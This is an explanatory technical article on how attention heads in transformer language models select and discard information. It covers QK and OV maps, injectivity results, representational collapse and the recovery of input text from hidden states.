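# Attention in transformers as information selection: what is kept and what is discarded

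## How attention works: scores, weights, values and the residual stream

Attention moves information between words inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. The network holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every word of its input. An attention layer changes each vector by adding a weighted average of information from other words' vectors, and it computes new weights for each input. In the sentence "The keys on the table are new", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "table". For a model to predict "are", attention has to carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to the point of prediction, because no other part of the network can. This transfer is selective, since some words receive far more weight than others and only part of each word's vector enters the average.

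Attention in transformers comes from machine translation. In neural translation systems of the early 2010s, an encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder turned that vector into a sentence in the target language. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the single vector was a bottleneck, and kept one vector for each source word instead. For each word of the translation, a small network scored all the source vectors, a function called softmax turned the scores into weights that sum to one, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the vectors. On English-to-French test sentences, their model reached 26.75 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), against 17.82 for the older design trained on the same data. It also translated sentences of 50 words or more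 well, while the older design did badly on them. Both systems still used a recurrent network to process sentences word by word. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence, used attention alone to connect the positions of a sentence, and named the result the Transformer. It was also built for translation and had an encoder and a decoder. Most later language models keep only the decoder, which predicts each next piece of text from the text before it. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that they also keep the 2017 formula for attention.

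### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. How a word is split can depend on what comes before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which often forms a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. To represent word order, some models add a position vector to the embedding, while others include position later, when they compute the attention scores.

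The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A standard transformer layer makes two additions. First comes the output of its attention heads, then the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

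At any depth, the state at position $i$ is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there. After the last layer, a matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the state by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so any information about earlier tokens that affects a prediction has passed through at least one attention head.

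Before a layer reads, it normalises. LayerNorm takes a vector $z$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain normalisation geometrically in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, ..., 1), and the division then rescales it to length $\sqrt{d}$. The 2017 Transformer normalised after each addition. Modern models normalise only the copy that enters each block, so the running sum stays intact. Some, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which rescales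 without subtracting the mean. The mean subtraction and the learned rescaling are fixed linear operations, so Elhage and colleagues fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices. Only the division remains, which rescales the whole vector at each position by a single number.

### What one attention head computes

An attention head is one unit of an attention layer, with four learned matrices of its own. Three of them turn each normalised state into a query, a key and a value:

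$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query at position $i$ represents what that position looks for, the key at position $j$ what position $j$ can be matched on, and the value what position $j$ hands over. All three have $d_h$ coordinates, where $d_h$ is the head dimension, usually far below the width $d$. (Queries and keys must have equal length, since the head multiplies them together. Values could differ, but seldom do.)

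The head compares position $i$ with position $j$ by taking the dot product of query and key, that is, by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of the head dimension gives the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because their typical size grows with the number of coordinates. If the coordinates of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$. For a head dimension of 128, the standard deviation is about 11.3, and two scores that far apart would produce weights in a ratio of more than 80,000 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that softmax then yields extremely small gradients, the signals from which the network learns. After the division, the standard deviation is 1, and two scores one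 standard deviation apart produce weights in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without it, a head could draw on the token that the model has to predict, because the model processes whole texts during training. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Since no token's state depends on what follows it, a model that is generating text can compute the keys and values of earlier tokens once and store them in the KV cache.

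Softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention weights. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{r \le i}\exp(s_{ir})}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head uses them to average the values, and its fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, brings the average back from $d_h$ coordinates to the full width $d$:

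$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O z_i$$

The vector $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

A layer runs many heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as one operation that joins the heads' averages $z_i$ end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and letting each head add its own $h_i$ independently. Layers have several heads because a single head produces only one set of weights for each position, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over positions reduces resolution. With several heads, a layer can draw on different positions and different kinds of information at the same time.

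Designers usually divide the model's width among the heads. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, notes that the projections then have about as many parameters as those of a single full-width head, and that scoring and averaging take about as much computation. In OpenAI's GPT-3, 96 heads of dimension 128 make up the width of 12,288 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

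| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Head dimension / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base version (2017) | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | 512 | 8 | 64 | 1/8 |
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 1/12 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1/32 |
| GPT-3 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 128 | 1/96 |

Head dimension grew much more slowly than width across these models. The largest GPT-3 has 9,216 heads in all, and each head compares tokens using 128 numbers computed from each token's 12,288.

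### Rank, null space and the two maps of a head

Four terms from linear algebra describe what a matrix such as $W_K$ does to a vector, and an object's shadow on flat ground at noon illustrates all four.

A projection, in the strict sense, maps a space onto a smaller part of itself and leaves alone whatever already lies there. The noon shadow keeps a point's position north–south and east–west and drops its height. (Writers on transformers use the word more loosely, for any multiplication by a learned matrix, and the names "query projection" and "output projection" follow that usage.)

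A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions in a larger space. For example, combinations of north and east cover the flat ground, which is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space.

The null space of a linear map is the set of vectors it sends to zero. For a shadow cast straight down, the null space is the vertical direction, so a bird's shadow stays in place when the bird rises straight up. In general, if $Wn = 0$, then $W(x+n) = Wx$ for every $x$.

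The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. The rank plus the dimension of the null space always equals the dimension of the input space. The shadow projection has rank 2 and a one-dimensional null space, which add up to the 3 dimensions of its input.

Layers in trained models use subspaces of the residual stream to pass information to later layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) analysed two language models and found that earlier layers write features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, into low-dimensional subspaces, and later layers read them from there.

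The four matrices of a head always act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score, and the definition of the value into the output, gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK map, determines where the head attends by producing a score from the states at two positions. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV map, determines what the head moves from a position and where in the residual stream it writes it. Both maps are $d \times d$ matrices, with about 151 million entries each in GPT-3, but their rank cannot exceed the head dimension $d_h$, which is 128, because everything that passes through them is reduced to a vector of $d_h$ numbers. The products are used for analysis. No practical system multiplies the pairs out, which Elhage and colleagues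 say would be horribly inefficient. Ferrando and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their formulas give the same maps as $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$.

### A worked example: "Cats red dog"

In a toy example, a model has a residual stream four coordinates wide. The first coordinate is 1 for a noun, the second for a plural, the third for a colour word and the fourth for a capital letter. The text begins with the tokens "Cats", "red" and "dog", followed by a lower-case verb. One head, with a head dimension of 1, is meant to signal at the verb's position whether a plural noun came before it. Trained models contain roughly similar heads. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often observed heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model conjugate verbs and choose pronouns.

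The head dimension is 1, so the query, key and value are single numbers. The key reads the noun coordinate, so $W_K = (1,0,0,0)$. The value reads the plural coordinate, so $W_V = (0,1,0,0)$. The output projection writes to the plural coordinate. The verb's own four coordinates are all 0, so its query of 3 must come from a bias, a constant that the head adds. The scaling factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ is 1, so it has no effect.

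| Token | Residual vector | Key | Score (3 × key) | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.488 |
| red | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.488 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 41.17, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is 0.488. The output projection turns this number into the vector (0, 0.488, 0, 0). The head adds that vector to the verb's residual stream, which raises the plural coordinate from 0 to 0.488 and leaves the other three at 0. This head's OV map is a 4 × 4 matrix with a 1 in the second row and second column and zeros elsewhere.

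The example simplifies in several ways. It averages over only the three earlier tokens, whereas a causal mask would also let the verb attend to itself. If the verb's key were 0, it would take a little weight from the other tokens, and the output would fall to 0.476. The example also omits LayerNorm, which, with $\gamma$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0, would turn "Cats" into about (0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58) and "dog" into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The two nouns would then no longer receive equal scores. The coordinates of a trained model also have no labels like those in the example. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A property such as "plural" therefore usually corresponds to a direction across many coordinates.

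## What it means for a transformer to lose information

The head in the "Cats red dog" example would add the same vector to the verb's state if the text read "dog red Cats", because its toy inputs carry no record of word order. The head has lost the word order, but the model may still have it, since the residual stream keeps a separate vector for each token and another head could compare their positions. People use "losing information" to describe both situations and three others.

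### Five senses of "lost"

| Sense | What happens to the difference between two inputs |
|---|---|
| Component collision | One component gives both inputs the same output |
| Model collision | The whole model gives both prompts exactly the same final state |
| Rounding loss | The exact states differ, but by less than the number format can express |
| Unread difference | The stored states differ, but no later component reads the difference |
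| Irrelevant difference | The correct prediction is the same for both inputs |

Components throughout a transformer map different inputs to the same output. For example, LayerNorm's mean subtraction turns both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2, 2) into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Attention heads also do this because their projections have low rank. The model as a whole may still lose no information, since the original vector stays in the residual stream.

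In a model collision, two different prompts end in the same final state, so the model has to make the same prediction for both. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a transformer with no causal mask and no positional information. Its attention averages depend only on the proportions of ones and zeros in a string, so it cannot count them and gives "10" and "1100" the same final state whatever its weights are.

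Rounding loss occurs because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has 128 values from 1 up to 2, spaced about 0.0078 apart. Exact arithmetic might give one prompt a coordinate of 1.001 and another 1.002, but bfloat16 stores both as 1.

A model can also preserve a difference in its states without using it. The last layer's states at earlier positions contain a good deal of information about the text, but the model uses only that layer's state at the last position to predict the next token.

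A difference is irrelevant if even a perfect predictor would ignore it. For example, knowing how often each side of a biased coin has come up helps predict the next toss, but knowing the order of the tosses doesn't. An unread difference, however, may be one the model needed to predict accurately.

### Mutual information and predictive sufficiency

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. For a prompt $X$ and a state $H$, it is

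$$I(X;H)=\sum_{x,h} p(x,h)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,h)}{p(x)\,p(h)}$$

Suppose four prompts are equally likely. If each has its own state, the state gives 2 bits of information about the prompt, enough to identify it. If two prompts share one state and the other two share another, the state gives only 1 bit.

The data-processing inequality limits what later steps can do. If a system computes $Z$ from $Y$ without looking at $X$ again, then

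$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

Each layer of a transformer computes its states from the states of the layer below, so the states at all positions, taken together, cannot gain information about the prompt as depth increases. If two prompts produce identical states at every position in one layer, no later layer can separate them. This limit does not apply to a single position, which can gain information from other positions through attention.

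Mutual information does not depend on how far apart the states are. If every prompt has its own exact state, $I(X;H)$ is at its maximum whether the states are ten units apart or a billionth of a unit. It also does not depend on how hard the information would be to extract or whether anyone needs it.

Predictive sufficiency addresses the question of need. Chedid calls a representation $S_t$ of the text so far predictively sufficient when it gives the same next-token probabilities as the full text:

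$$P(X_{t+1}\mid X_{1:t}) = P(X_{t+1}\mid S_t)$$

His example is a sequence of As and Bs from one of two sources, which are equally likely at the start. One source produces A with probability 0.8, the other with probability 0.2. After "AAB", the A-heavy source is four times as likely as the other, so the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. "ABA" and "BAA" give the same probability, because the prediction depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten symbols, but only 11 possible values of this difference. A model that kept only the difference would discard most of its input and still predict as well as possible.

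Chedid also separates two causes of poor predictions, using a decomposition from earlier work by Silva and colleagues. Let $p^*$ be the best prediction from the full text, $p^S$ the best prediction from the representation, and $\hat p$ the prediction that the model actually makes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(p^*\,\|\,\hat p) \;=\; I(X_{t+1};X_{1:t}\mid S_t)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,D(p^S\,\|\,\hat p)$$

Here $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the true distribution is $p$. The term $I(X_{t+1};X_{1:t}\mid S_t)$ is the extra loss caused by the representation, and the last term is the extra loss caused by the prediction head, the part of the model that turns the representation into probabilities. For example, two equally likely texts might have next-token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) but share one representation. The best available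 prediction for both is (0.5, 0.5), which adds an average of 0.368 nats of loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the head outputs (0.6, 0.4) instead, it adds another 0.020 nats.

If every text has its own exact representation, the representation term in the formula is zero and all prediction error falls under the head term. Proving that a model never gives two prompts the same representation would therefore establish predictive sufficiency, but not that the model predicts well.

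### The argument that language models lose nothing

Such a proof exists for an idealised model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final state at the last position for prompt $s$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the model's parameters after $T$ steps of training. They prove that, with probability one over the random starting parameters,

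$$s\neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

A map with this property is injective. The proof holds the prompts fixed and treats the parameters as the variable.

It starts from the premise that the final state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that near every point the function equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, as well as quotients whose denominator is never zero. Embeddings, learned projections and softmax are therefore analytic. LayerNorm is too, because its usual implementation includes a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The feed-forward network is analytic with GELU, a common smooth activation function, but not with ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

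An analytic function cannot be zero throughout one region and nonzero elsewhere. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is therefore either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct a parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the construction turns off the rest of the network, so that the last state is just a token embedding plus a position vector. If they differ only at an earlier position, one head attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies that token.

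The set of parameters for which two given prompts collide therefore has zero volume in parameter space. With finitely many prompts there are finitely many pairs, so the set of parameters for which at least one pair collides also has zero volume. Standard initialisation draws the parameters from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so with probability one no two prompts collide at initialisation.

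Training by gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1 keeps the probability of a collision at zero, because the parameters still have a continuous distribution after every step. Each step replaces $\theta$ by $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it cannot flatten a region of parameter space that has volume into one that has none. The argument also covers training on small batches of data.

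von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the states at every layer and to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. He also lists common practices that the proof does not cover, among them clipping gradients and updating the parameters in low precision. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a further extension, from the final state to the next-token probabilities.

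The separating construction relies on a position vector, which models that encode position only in their attention scores do not have. Suppose such a model reads a prompt made of one repeated token, with no start token before it. All the values in the first layer are equal, so their weighted average is the same vector whatever the weights are, and the same holds in every later layer. The prompts "a", "a a" and "a a a" therefore end in exactly the same state, whatever the model's parameters. Adding a start token with a different value allows these states to differ. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related weakness in trained models, whose first attention layer fails to distinguish the first token from a run of identical tokens.

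More generally, the theorem sets no minimum distance between states. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that anyone can build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, but that ordinary training produces one with probability zero. But training can come very close. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the output vectors of tokens absent from the training data converge to nearly the same vector, and finds signs of this in Google's Gemma 3 models, which reserve 99 unused tokens. Nearly equal vectors satisfy the theorem, yet the model has difficulty distinguishing the tokens.

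### Collision tests and the recovery of text

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and computer code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The state vectors also get longer with depth, so the increase in distance doesn't by itself show that they are better separated. When von Strauss rescaled for length in Llama-3 and Qwen models, separation stayed roughly constant across layers.

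In a more demanding test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. Both tests cover a tiny share of possible prompts. With Gemma's vocabulary, single-token prompts alone form 34 billion pairs.

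Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either. When the states were rounded instead, von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose states can still take very many values, whereas rounding the states makes nearby states identical.

If no two prompts produce the same state, someone who has the states can in principle work out the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this one token at a time. Under a causal mask, the state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, and keeps that token. Once the first token is known, the state at position 2 depends only on the second token, so SIPIT repeats the search there and at each later position. It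 uses gradients to choose the order in which it tries candidates. A text of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes at most $T \times V$ trials. SIPIT still recovers the text if the error in each observed state is less than half the smallest distance between two candidates' states.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took 3,890 seconds.

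SIPIT needs the states at every position. At each step it already has the preceding text, so it only has to identify one token. It does this from the state at that token's own position, where the residual stream began as the token's embedding. Its success therefore shows little about how much of a long prompt survives in the last state. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, a similar search using only the last state would have roughly $10^{94}$ candidate texts, compared with 1 million trials for SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future work. Later authors sometimes miss this distinction. For example, Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from a single last-token state.

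In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on the same kind of data, the last-layer states of GPT-2 at all positions. For each position, their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches the observed state, then looks for the nearest real token. It exactly recovered 66.9% of 10-token web prompts when it checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position, and 97.5% when it checked up to 10,000 and used twice as many optimisation steps. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and recovered all of the prompts in their comparison, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

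Noise can make information in a transformer's states unrecoverable. Bell recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly from clean sequences of states. He then added random noise, with more on the coordinates to which the model's predictions are less sensitive, and recovered none.

These results matter for privacy because anyone who obtains a model's stored states at every position, for instance from a leaked KV cache, may be able to reconstruct the user's text word for word.

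### Representational collapse

A year before the injectivity theorem, Barbero and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict it. They compared a prompt with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token, and showed that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows. They called this representational collapse.

In a simplified case, a head gives equal weight to all $n$ tokens of a prompt. The last token has value 1 and the others have value 0, so the average is $1/n$. Adding another copy of the last token changes the average to $2/(n+1)$, and the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as $n$ grows. The head adds its average to the residual stream, where the last token's coordinate is already 1 in both prompts.

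| Tokens in the shorter prompt | Exact result | With one more copy | Difference | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1000 | 1.1818 | 0.0818 | 1.1016 and 1.1797 |
| 100 | 1.0100 | 1.0198 | 0.0098 | 1.0078 and 1.0234 |
| 1,000 | 1.0010 | 1.0020 | 0.0010 | 1 and 1 |

With 1,000 tokens the exact results still differ, but the stored results are identical.

The theorem also covers unequal weights. Its main assumptions are that the vectors stay bounded and that the influence of position on the attention scores fades to zero with distance. The difference between the two averages is then at most the total change in the weights of the shared tokens plus the weight of the extra token. Both shrink to zero as $n$ grows, because softmax divides a total weight of 1 among more and more tokens. The next layer therefore receives two nearly equal states, and the same argument applies at each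 layer.

Both prompts must end in the same token, because otherwise the residual connection would carry two different embeddings forward and the states might stay apart. The assumption about position also matters. Barbero and colleagues show that if one prompt produces scores of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another produces 0, 1, 0, 1, the total difference between their weights approaches 0.92 instead of zero. A suitable way of encoding position might therefore prevent the collapse. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory beyond the repeated last token by proving that decoder-only transformers are continuous in a more general sense. The difficulty is that changing an early token can have a large effect on the tokens just after it, which have few others to average over.

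To measure the effect in a trained model, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B pairs of strings that differed by one final "1". When the strings consisted only of ones, the difference between the final states shrank nearly to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. With random digits before the end, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

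They also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model at the time, on simple copying. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. In counting tasks, it often answered "100" for sequences of very different lengths.

The copying failures are weaker evidence for the theorem than the Gemma measurements are. A row of ones ending in zero and a row ending in one have different last tokens, so the theorem does not cover the pair. Barbero and colleagues attribute the copying errors partly to over-squashing, in which late tokens have few paths to the final state. A hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1" improved the answers considerably. So at those lengths the model could still carry the zero forward, and its errors without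 the hint came at least partly from failing to use it.

The 300-digit figure describes one model from 2024 and is weak evidence about current systems. Later work has examined the states of newer models directly. For Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. For the pairs hardest to separate, this ratio shrank steadily as prompts became longer. Nikolaou and colleagues measured plain distance in GPT-2 Small and found that the minimum rose over short lengths and then levelled off. The trend depends on the measure, and neither study focused on repeated tokens, where the theorem predicts the fastest collapse.

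### How both results can hold

Injectivity requires the final states of any two different prompts to be more than zero distance apart. Collapse means that some of these distances approach zero as prompts grow. The function $1/n$ has both properties, since it never takes the same value for two different whole numbers, but its values get closer together as $n$ grows. At 1,000 and 1,001 they differ by only about $10^{-6}$, which is the threshold used in the collision tests.

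The two groups also examined different prompts. Barbero and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differ by one extra copy of the final token after a long run of identical tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled ordinary text and code, where such pairs are rare. In the table's terms, the injectivity theorem rules out model collisions in exact arithmetic, and representational collapse leads to rounding loss on real computers.

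For long prompts, a counting argument shows that some collisions are unavoidable in finite precision. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

and can therefore take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. With a vocabulary of $2^{17}$ tokens (131,072, close to that of Llama-3.1-8B), there are $2^{17n}$ sequences of $n$ tokens. Once $17n$ exceeds 65,536, which happens at 3,856 tokens, there are more sequences than states. Some of them must share a state, no matter how the model works or how long it has trained.

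The argument does not identify which sequences collide, and almost all of the sequences it counts are random strings that nobody would write. Ordinary text is much more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so a model might still give every plausible document of that length its own state. The limit also does not apply to the states at all positions together, because each new token adds at most 17 bits of text but another 65,536 bits of storage in every layer. This is why SIPIT can work on long prompts.

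### How much can be read back from one state

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) measured how much of a prompt another network can recover from the last token's final state alone. He froze a pretrained model and trained a decoder to reconstruct the whole input from that one vector, using inputs from FineWeb, a varied collection of web text. The percentages are the share of tokens the decoder identified correctly.

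| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

(BERT is an older model without a causal mask, so the injectivity theorem does not cover it.)

Storage capacity does not explain the low figures. By the count above, 512 tokens need at most 8,704 bits, and a state of only 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384. Badger also trained networks of the same general design, called autoencoders, to reproduce their input from a single vector. A transformer of this kind recovered 95.4% of tokens at a length of 256. A single state can therefore hold most of a passage in readable form, but training on next-token prediction does not lead the model to store it that way. Badger argues that this is because predicting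 the next token usually requires only a handful of earlier ones.

A failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is absent, because a better decoder might find it. Badger checked that his method does not seriously underestimate autoencoders, but autoencoders learn to produce states that a decoder can use, and a language model might store the same information in a form that is harder to decode. The subject matter also affects the result. At length 16, the decoder for BERT recovered 72.3% of tokens on mathematical text and 40.2% on general web text.

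Badger's comparison with untrained networks shows that injectivity implies little about readability. At a length of 512, a decoder recovered 4.7% of tokens from a transformer with random weights and 5.0% from the same design after training on next-token prediction. The injectivity theorem also applies at random initialisation, so an untrained model can give every prompt its own state and still leave almost nothing that this decoder can read. Badger distinguishes three meanings of "invertible". The first is that a model is one-to-one and onto over all possible vectors, which no ordinary transformer is. The second is that it gives a different state to each input in a finite set, which he says practically all models do. The third is that someone can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100.

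In a separate experiment, Bell tested which parts of a state the rest of the model uses. Halfway through each model, he identified the 128 directions of the last token's state along which small changes affect the loss most. He then removed either those directions or everything else, and let the remaining layers run. Removing the 128 directions changed the next-token probabilities by an average of only 0.06 nats in Mistral-7B and 0.20 nats in Qwen3-14B. Keeping only those directions changed them by 5 to 10 nats. Two prompts whose states differed only along the 128 directions would therefore usually receive almost the same prediction, even though the states fully preserve the difference.

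The result is surprising because the loss is most sensitive to these directions. Bell notes that sensitivity to small changes does not predict the effect of removing a whole component. For the larger models, he estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and they changed when he split the examples in half. In GPT-2 models the pattern reversed, and removing the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only those directions.

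## Choosing where to look and choosing what to carry

A transformer's states can preserve a difference that no later component reads. When the difference lies at an earlier token, attention can bring it forward by giving the token a different weight or by taking a different vector from it. A head's QK map determines the weights, and its OV map determines the vectors. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two choices are completely separable. The weight between two positions depends on the states at both, but the vector depends only on the state at the source. If two later positions give "Cats" the same weight, they receive the same contribution from it, however much their own states differ.

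### The score as a sum of products

Without biases, the attention score is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in each of the two states when the other stays fixed. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, turns the rank limit of the QK map $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ into a limit on the number of comparisons:

$$M=\sum_{r=1}^{d_h}\sigma_r\,u_r w_r^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{r=1}^{d_h}\sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot x_i)(w_r\cdot x_j)$$

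Each term multiplies $\sigma_r$ by how far the destination's state points along $u_r$ and by how far the source's state points along $w_r$. One term might pair "is a verb" at the destination with "is a noun" at the source. A head in the largest GPT-3 has at most 128 such terms.

### What the score leaves out

If $W_K n=0$, adding $n$ to a source's state doesn't change its key or the score it gets from any query. In the largest GPT-3, the null spaces of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ each have at least 12,288 − 128 = 12,160 dimensions. Two tokens can therefore differ in many ways and still receive the same weight from every position.

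The limit is much tighter for any single query, because the score also equals $(W_K^\top q_i)\cdot x_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ and so depends on only one direction in the source's state. The 128 dimensions let that direction differ between queries.

The score also merges different reasons for a match into one number. With a head dimension of 2, the query (1, 2) has a dot product of 3 with both the key (3, 0) and the key (1, 1). The first key matches strongly on the first coordinate and the second matches moderately on both coordinates, but softmax receives the same score for each key.

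Softmax then drops the overall level of the scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+c)}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir}+c)}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}$$

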